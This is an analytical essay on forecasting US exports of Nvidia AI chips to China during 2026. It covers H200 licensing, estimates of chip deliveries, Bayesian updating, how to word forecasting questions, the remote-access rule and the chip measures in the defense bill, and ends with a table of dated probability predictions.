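Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the study of verification methods with Avellar, forecast that China would acquire computing power equivalent to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 Blackwell chips in 2026, with a 90 percent range from 150,000 to 600,000. Lawfully imported H200s would make up about 60 percent and Huawei's chips about 25 percent. The rest would be smuggled chips and Huawei chips made illegally abroad. He put Huawei's share so low because he thought a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would limit its output, and he called all his numbers rough.

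A B300 performs about 2.4 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H200, so the forecast implies:

320,000 × 0.60 × 2.4 ≈ 460,000 H200s

Nvidia seems to have sold 80,000 to 150,000 licensed chips to China by 25 October, between a sixth and a third of that number, and has since stopped shipping. Grunewald's forecast of the total may still prove accurate. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 530,000 H100e in 2025, nearly three times what Grunewald expected it to produce in 2026. If Huawei only repeats that output, and the smaller sources match his forecast, China will acquire 725,000 to 795,000 H100e this year, a range that includes his central figure of about 770,000. But lawful H200s would then make up only 11 to 19 percent of the total.

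Even this verdict depends on what "acquire" means. If 600,000 H200s are in Hong Kong and belong to Chinese buyers, Grunewald underestimated how many they would acquire.

Readers can easily mistake the maximum a rule allows for a forecast of sales. In March 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* that the January rule could allow 787,000 to one million H200s, based on half of past American sales. Nvidia has sold 8 to 19 percent of that. This doesn't make the estimate wrong, because IFP did not predict that anyone would use the whole allowance.

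Conditional scenarios are even harder to score. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* appeared on 7 December 2025, a day before President Trump's announcement. It compared how much computing power the United States and China would gain from chips made in 2026 under nine export scenarios. The American gain would be 21 to 49 times China's with no exports or smuggling, but could be as little as 1.2 times China's with unlimited H200 exports. The actual policy allowed exports but capped them, so neither scenario occurred. An earlier IFP study of the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip, cannot be scored because the president refused to allow the chip's export.

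In its December study, IFP expected Chinese companies to have strong reasons to buy H200s in volume, partly because China had imposed no restrictions on the chip. Demand was strong, but Chinese officials reportedly began refusing imports the next month. IFP had noted that Chinese regulators had banned two weaker Nvidia chips, so there was already reason to expect the same for the H200. The research firm TrendForce also expected high demand, in a forecast published by I-Connect007, but said sales would depend on whether the Chinese authorities allowed the chip. It did not say how likely they were to block it.

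Nvidia's guidance was closer than most outside figures, although the company may not have meant it as a prediction. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company forecast $108 billion of revenue for the quarter to October and assumed no data center computing revenue from China. Revenue came to $115.8 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China accounts for less than a third of the difference. A year earlier, Nvidia had also left the H20 out of its forecast, and the chip brought in about $50 million, so zero was a good estimate in 2025 but $2.4 billion too low in 2026.

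### Estimating deliveries step by step

Suppose that an analyst in late January 2026 wanted to estimate how many licensed H200s would arrive in mainland China by the end of the year. The calculation starts with the ceiling and multiplies it by the share that gets through each step:

| Step | Low | Central | High | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips the rule allows | 787,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 | Half of past American sales |
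| BIS approves | 20% | 50% | 80% | Case-by-case review under untried conditions |
| China permits the import | 5% | 25% | 80% | Reported refusals, except for uses such as university research |
| Buyers accept the US terms and order | 50% | 80% | 95% | Orders for over two million chips, but intrusive screening |
| Chips pass testing and arrive by December | 50% | 75% | 95% | About 700,000 chips already in stock |

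IFP published the ceiling in March but based it on sales data that largely existed in January. The order and stock figures are also IFP's, taken from press reports. The percentages are judgments, and anyone choosing them today already knows how 2026 turned out, so the example can only illustrate the arithmetic, not test the method's accuracy.

The central figures give:

900,000 × 0.50 × 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.75 ≈ 68,000 chips

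Multiplying all the low figures gives about 2,000, and multiplying all the high ones gives about 580,000. If the steps were independent, either extreme would be very unlikely, because all four would have to go badly or all four go well.

### Why the steps move together

The steps of the H200 concession were connected, because progress in trade talks could make BIS more generous, Chinese officials more relaxed and buyers more confident in the same week. BIS also approved chips in a few large batches. According to J News Network, the 879,868 chips approved by May came from 21 applications, so the total could move by hundreds of thousands if a few officials changed their minds.

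The next table keeps the central percentages from January as averages but splits them between two scenarios, open trade with a 25 percent chance and restricted trade with a 75 percent chance.

| Step | Open | Restricted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS approves | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| China permits the import | 70% | 10% | 25% |
| Buyers order | 95% | 75% | 80% |
| Chips arrive by December | 90% | 70% | 75% |
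| Chips arriving, from 900,000 | 431,000 | 19,000 | 122,000 |

The expected number is now 122,000, almost twice the 68,000 from multiplying the averages. The 68,000 was also misleading as a forecast, because neither situation produces a number close to it.

Multiplying would have given the right answer if each percentage had taken the earlier steps into account. In this example, BIS approves twice as much when trade is open, so a large number of approvals is a sign of open trade. The Chinese percentage should therefore be 34, which gives more weight to the situation in which more chips reach that step. An analyst who estimates the chance of Chinese permission without taking the many American approvals into account will use 25.

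Completing one step can also make another less likely. BIS required lists of remote users partly because Congress worried about military use, and the same lists may have made Chinese officials and buyers less willing to go ahead. When one government's conditions annoy the other, multiplying the averages for each step gives too high an estimate.

### Updating the estimate

Bayes's rule gives the size of the change that new evidence justifies. It is easiest to use with odds:

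new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if trade is open ÷ chance of the evidence if it is restricted)

In January the odds that trade was open were 1 to 3. By mid-May BIS had approved sales to around ten Chinese firms, but Nvidia had delivered nothing. Nvidia had a license by February and plenty of stock, so the chance of no deliveries by May might be 20 percent if trade was open, compared with 80 percent if it was restricted.

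1/3 × (0.20 ÷ 0.80) = 1/12

Odds of 1 to 12 mean a chance of about 8 percent that trade was open. The estimate of arrivals falls to:

(1 × 431,000 + 12 × 19,000) ÷ 13 ≈ 51,000 chips

The estimate depends on how much more likely the missing deliveries were under restricted trade. It would be 78,000 if they were twice as likely and 35,000 if they were eight times as likely.

Repeated reports of the same fact should count only once. Invezz's *Nvidia B300 server prices in China surge amid supply crunch* (2026) reported on 30 April that shipments had not begun. The May reports described the same lack of shipments a few weeks later, so an analyst who updated fully on each would have become too confident.

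By July the evidence fitted neither situation. Kessler told Congress that very few chips had gone to China, which suggested restricted trade. But Chinese officials were reportedly letting companies import limited quantities, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all. An analyst should then add a third situation, in which China rations imports. Suppose buyers used 95 percent of a 200,000-chip quota and 40 percent of those chips arrived by December:

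200,000 × 0.95 × 0.40 = 76,000 chips

With less than half the year left, open trade might bring 215,000 chips and restricted trade 9,000. Probabilities of 70 percent for rationing, 25 percent for restricted trade and 5 percent for open trade give an estimate of about 66,000 chips.

| Date | New evidence | Estimated arrivals by December | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Rule published; Chinese refusals reported | 122,000 | 19,000 or 431,000 |
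| May | About ten firms approved, no deliveries | 51,000 | The same, with restricted trade far likelier |
| July | Very few shipped; Chinese quotas reported | 66,000 | 9,000 to 215,000 |
| August | About 10,000 chips each for ByteDance and Tencent | 75,000 | 30,000 to 200,000 |
| November | Several firms with about 10,000 each; Nvidia stops shipping | 60,000 | 30,000 to 120,000 |

The August estimate assumes that five to ten companies would each receive a similar batch by December. The November estimate assumes three to ten companies, plus a few chips released from Hong Kong.

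After May, the central estimate changed little, but the range became much narrower. Updating helped mainly by ruling out the very large numbers that a reader of the January rule might have expected.

The question concerns the mainland, so the reported stock in Hong Kong matters mainly for how much could arrive later. IFP estimated that Nvidia had as many as 950,000 H200s in March, if it had sold none of its earlier stock. The reported 600,000 were therefore physically possible, which slightly raises the chance that they exist and that Nvidia still owned many of them.

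### When to trust the announcement

An analyst can also compare what an announcement implied with what a continuation of recent sales implied. Nvidia's sales to China provide four cases:

| Event | Next quarter if the trend continued | What the announcement implied | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025: H20 needs a license | At least $4.6 billion | No sales | No sales |
| July 2025: H20 licenses promised | No sales | $2 billion to $5 billion | About $50 million |
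| First half of 2026: H200 sales approved | Less than $890 million | At least $7 billion over time | $2.4 billion |
| November 2026: Nvidia stops shipping | $2.4 billion | No sales | Known in late February 2027 |

The $7 billion is the value of the minimum number of Nvidia chips BIS could have approved by May, at about $25,600 each. In the H20 cases, the announcement correctly predicted the outcome when one company had to stop selling, while the trend did so when foreign buyers had to start buying. The H200 result was between the two.

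An announcement deserves more weight under three conditions:

- **Legal text is in force.** The April 2025 letter bound Nvidia at once. The May 2025 promise to replace the AI Diffusion Rule bound nobody, and BIS took 18 months to act on it.
- **One actor can carry it out.** BIS can stop an American exporter without anyone's help. It cannot make a Chinese customs officer admit a chip or an Emirati contractor finish a building.
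- **The government has already punished violators.** Treasury fines reduced American trade with sanctioned countries, as the study of sanctions penalties found. Companies have less reason to take a new rule seriously if nobody has paid for breaking the last one.

Delivery data deserve more weight when change is slow, when many people must act, or when the government has reversed itself before. Construction in the Gulf meets the first two conditions, and no announcement can make a half-finished building ready to run chips a month later. US policy toward China meets the third. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the Chinese debate over the H200, recounts the argument that Chinese firms would worry about interrupted supply even after US approval. Each reversal therefore gives buyers a reason to respond less to the next concession.

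These conditions can conflict. The Affiliates Rule had a legal text and needed action from only one agency, but the US government had reversed similar measures and was in the middle of trade talks. The earlier reversals were the better guide. When a rule is also useful in a negotiation, an analyst should ask what the other country would offer to have it removed.

### When delivery data miss a turn

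Delivery data describe the past, so they are least reliable just after a policy changes. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia reported its best quarter of licensed sales to China, $2.4 billion, and announced the same day that the shipments had stopped. Those sales represent about 89,000 chips at the $27,000 per chip that IFP reports for Chinese orders. An analyst who extended the trend would have expected another 89,000 by the end of January, although Nvidia planned to ship none.

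Evidence of the remote-access rule's effect will take longer to arrive. Operators have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licenses, and Nvidia's current quarter ends before then, on 31 January. The next quarter ends in early May, and Nvidia will probably report it in late May, so its accounts can't show the rule's full effect until six months after the rule began. Data on who rents chips abroad matter more, but they have no regular release schedule.

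Accounting details can also look like a turn. Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for the current quarter is 12 percent above the last one, but secwatch.observer notes that the quarter has an extra week. Revenue per week would rise only about 4 percent:

($130 billion ÷ 14) ÷ ($115.8 billion ÷ 13) ≈ 1.04

Until delivery data arrive, an analyst can use faster but weaker evidence, such as unofficial prices, company statements and reports from anonymous officials. It is safer to widen the forecast range immediately and move the central estimate only when two kinds of evidence agree. For example, news of a new restriction and a jump in Chinese server prices are better evidence together than either is alone, unless sellers raised prices because they had read the news.

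### Writing questions that can be answered

Forecasting platforms and policy reports often ask whether the United States has "allowed" sales or whether chips have "gone to" China. For the H200, small differences in wording change the answer by months:

| Question | When the answer became yes |
|---|---|
| Will the US government allow H200 sales to China? | 8 December 2025 (statement), 15 January 2026 (rule) or February 2026 (first license) |
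| Will China approve H200 imports? | March 2026 according to Jensen Huang; not formally by 21 May according to MLex; small quotas by July |
| Will Nvidia ship H200s to China under license? | By 26 July 2026 |
| Will licensed H200s reach mainland China? | August 2026, according to two unnamed people |
| Will 100,000 licensed H200s reach mainland China? | Not confirmed by early December 2026 |

The second question is the hardest to answer. According to IFP, Huang said in mid-March that Nvidia would restart production after securing Chinese approvals, and Invezz wrote in April that both governments had given approval. Neither account makes clear whether that meant a formal decision, a private assurance to one company or a permit for particular chips.

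Good questions follow a few rules:

- **Name the step and the place.** "Arrive" needs a destination, and the question should say whether Hong Kong counts.
- **Name the product and the seller.** The approvals for China, for example, covered AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's.
- **Choose the unit.** Chips, dollars and H100e can give different answers, especially when a buyer switches to a weaker chip.
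- **Name the evidence, and wait for it.** If a question depends on Nvidia's accounts for January, it should close in January and resolve in March.
- **Fix the date of any list.** CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the approved buyers included companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Inquisitr adds that some joined the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses. A question about approvals for "listed companies" must say when the company had to be on the list.
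- **Make conditions explicit.** If a question asks what will happen "if the bill passes", it should be void if the bill fails.
- **Decide what anonymous reports can settle.** Otherwise the Hong Kong stock could make a question resolve yes on the word of two people.

A clear question might read: "In its results for the quarter ending 31 January 2027, will Nvidia report more than $500 million of revenue from licensed H200-generation chips sold to China, including Hong Kong?" It would resolve by 31 March 2027, based on Nvidia's filings and earnings call. If Nvidia gives no figure but says it shipped none of these chips, the answer is no. If it doesn't address these sales, the question is void.

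### Stating estimates of computing power

Policy reports that give a figure for "China's compute" should say whether it counts chips by location, owner or user, and which kind of arithmetic it measures. In IFP's scenario without exports, the US advantage over China in compute ranges from 21 to 49 times, depending only on whether compute is measured in the usual 8-bit arithmetic or in 4-bit arithmetic, which Blackwell chips support and the H200 does not.

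The report should also give the assumption that matters most. In its second article, ChinaTalk calculated that China needed at least 558,000 H100e to train and run its models, then allowed for chips that were idle, in transit or in reserve. It assumed that Chinese companies were using 20 percent of their whole fleet at a time:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The answer would be 1.9 million at 30 percent and 3.7 million at 15 percent. The close match with the other ChinaTalk estimate depends on a number that comes from conversations with people in the industry. ChinaTalk was confident only that its figure was right to within a factor of ten. Its 90 percent range is much narrower, so a careful report would quote both the range and that caveat.

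An analyst could write, "At the end of 2025, Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100e (90 percent range 1.8 to 4.8 million), including smuggled chips and chips rented abroad." Licensed chips belong in that total only once they have arrived. Until then, the analyst can list them separately as approved, sold or in transit, with the date of the evidence.

### The remote-access rule

BIS's November 2026 rule meets only some of the conditions for trusting an announcement. Its legal text is in force, and BIS can refuse new chips to operators that ignore it. But many operators in many countries must comply, BIS has not yet punished anyone under it, and the administration has suspended or reversed other controls during trade talks.

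ChinaTalk's estimate of the chips that Chinese firms use remotely, 1.03 million H100e, is a starting point. There is no shortage of chips to rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025 are commercially available. A rough estimate of how far the rule might reduce Chinese use by the middle of 2027 needs five more assumptions:

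- 90 percent of the remote use is above the threshold of about 760 H200s.
- 80 percent of that falls outside the exemption for recommender systems.
- BIS has not licensed 60 percent of the remainder.
- Operators comply with the rule for 60 percent of the unlicensed use.
- There is an 80 percent chance that the rule is still in force.

1.03 million × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.80 ≈ 210,000 H100e

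That is a fall of about 20 percent. If BIS suspends the rule, the effect will be close to zero, and if it keeps the rule, the fall will be about 270,000, or 26 percent. The steps are linked here too, because an administration that wants to please the Chinese government could also grant more licenses and overlook violations.

The largest unknown is probably how operators will comply. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS would count them together and whether to separate the chips that serve Chinese customers. Some operators could lawfully stay below the threshold this way, and their Chinese customers would then spread their work among many small sites, which would work better for running finished models than for training large ones.

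ChinaTalk's estimate of remote use ranges from 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e, so a new estimate of the total could not reliably detect a fall of 210,000. It would be easier to follow a few large clusters. If in mid-2027 ByteDance is still using the Johor cluster that Oracle runs for it, the next question is whether Oracle has a license, relies on the exemption or has reduced the cluster's size.

### The chip measures in the defense bill

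Congress is considering three chip measures as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes them as follows:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
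- The Chip Security Act, the bill on location checks, would have the Commerce Department make companies track exported AI chips or monitor their inventories.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, with 150 days for partner countries to align their own controls.

The measures have gained support since the summer. On 15 July, WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks had put his bill into the Senate version of the NDAA. Two days later, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described the move to include all three measures. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval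 needed from lawmakers.

The same day, senators from both parties on Scott's committee pressed Huang about smuggling (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In 2025, Nvidia, with White House backing, had helped remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defense bill. Banks said at the hearing that Huang now claimed to support his bill. That makes a similar removal less likely, although the White House could still object.

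Congress has passed the defense bill every year for more than half a century, so it is very likely to become law. The three chip measures in it are less certain to survive. If each had a 70 percent chance of staying in, independent of the others, the chance that all three survive would be 34 percent. But the leaders agreed to add them as a group and could drop them the same way, so 60 percent is a more reasonable estimate.

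The bill's ban would probably change lawful deliveries very little at first, because BIS already refuses Blackwell sales to China. It would mainly stop the president from allowing such sales in a trade deal, until about mid-2028 if the bill becomes law this month. Analysts should therefore lower their estimate of the chance of a future Blackwell concession, but not their estimate of current Blackwell deliveries.

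The tracking requirement would need a further rule from the Commerce Department. BIS took 38 days to write the H200 rule, which the president wanted, and about 16 months to turn a reported draft on Southeast Asia into law. Some companies may act before there is a rule. Faisal reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require smaller AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software, which can support US government audits.

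These estimates date from early December 2026:

| Prediction | Chance | Evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS extends the suspension of the Affiliates Rule | 80% | Federal Register | 10 January 2027 |
| The defense bill becomes law | 93% | Congressional record | 31 January 2027 |
| The defense law bans Blackwell-class sales to China | 70% | Text of the law | 31 January 2027 |
| The defense law includes all three chip measures | 60% | Text of the law | 31 January 2027 |
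| The remote-access rule is still in force | 88% | Federal Register | 17 February 2027 |
| BIS postpones the deadline for existing remote services, by suspending the rule or otherwise | 35% | Federal Register or BIS guidance | 17 February 2027 |
| Nvidia reports over $500 million of licensed H200-generation sales to China for the quarter to 31 January | 7% | Nvidia's results | 31 March 2027 |
| BIS announces a penalty under the remote-access rule | 7% | BIS press releases | 31 December 2027 |
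| The Commerce Department publishes a rule requiring chip tracking | 25% | Federal Register | 31 December 2027 |

The 35 percent chance of a postponement reflects the long review times in the CSIS survey. BIS might prefer to extend the deadline, but it could also leave it in place without enforcing it, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

The outcome of the first prediction is also evidence about the others. If BIS lets the Affiliates Rule return in January, the trade truce is probably weakening, and the remote-access rule is more likely to survive. Forecasters already expect another extension, so granting one should change the other estimates very little.

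Once the dates have passed, anyone can score these predictions with the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated chance and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. The 88 percent prediction would score 0.014 if correct and 0.774 if wrong. Nine predictions are too few to judge a method, especially when one trade deal could decide several of them.
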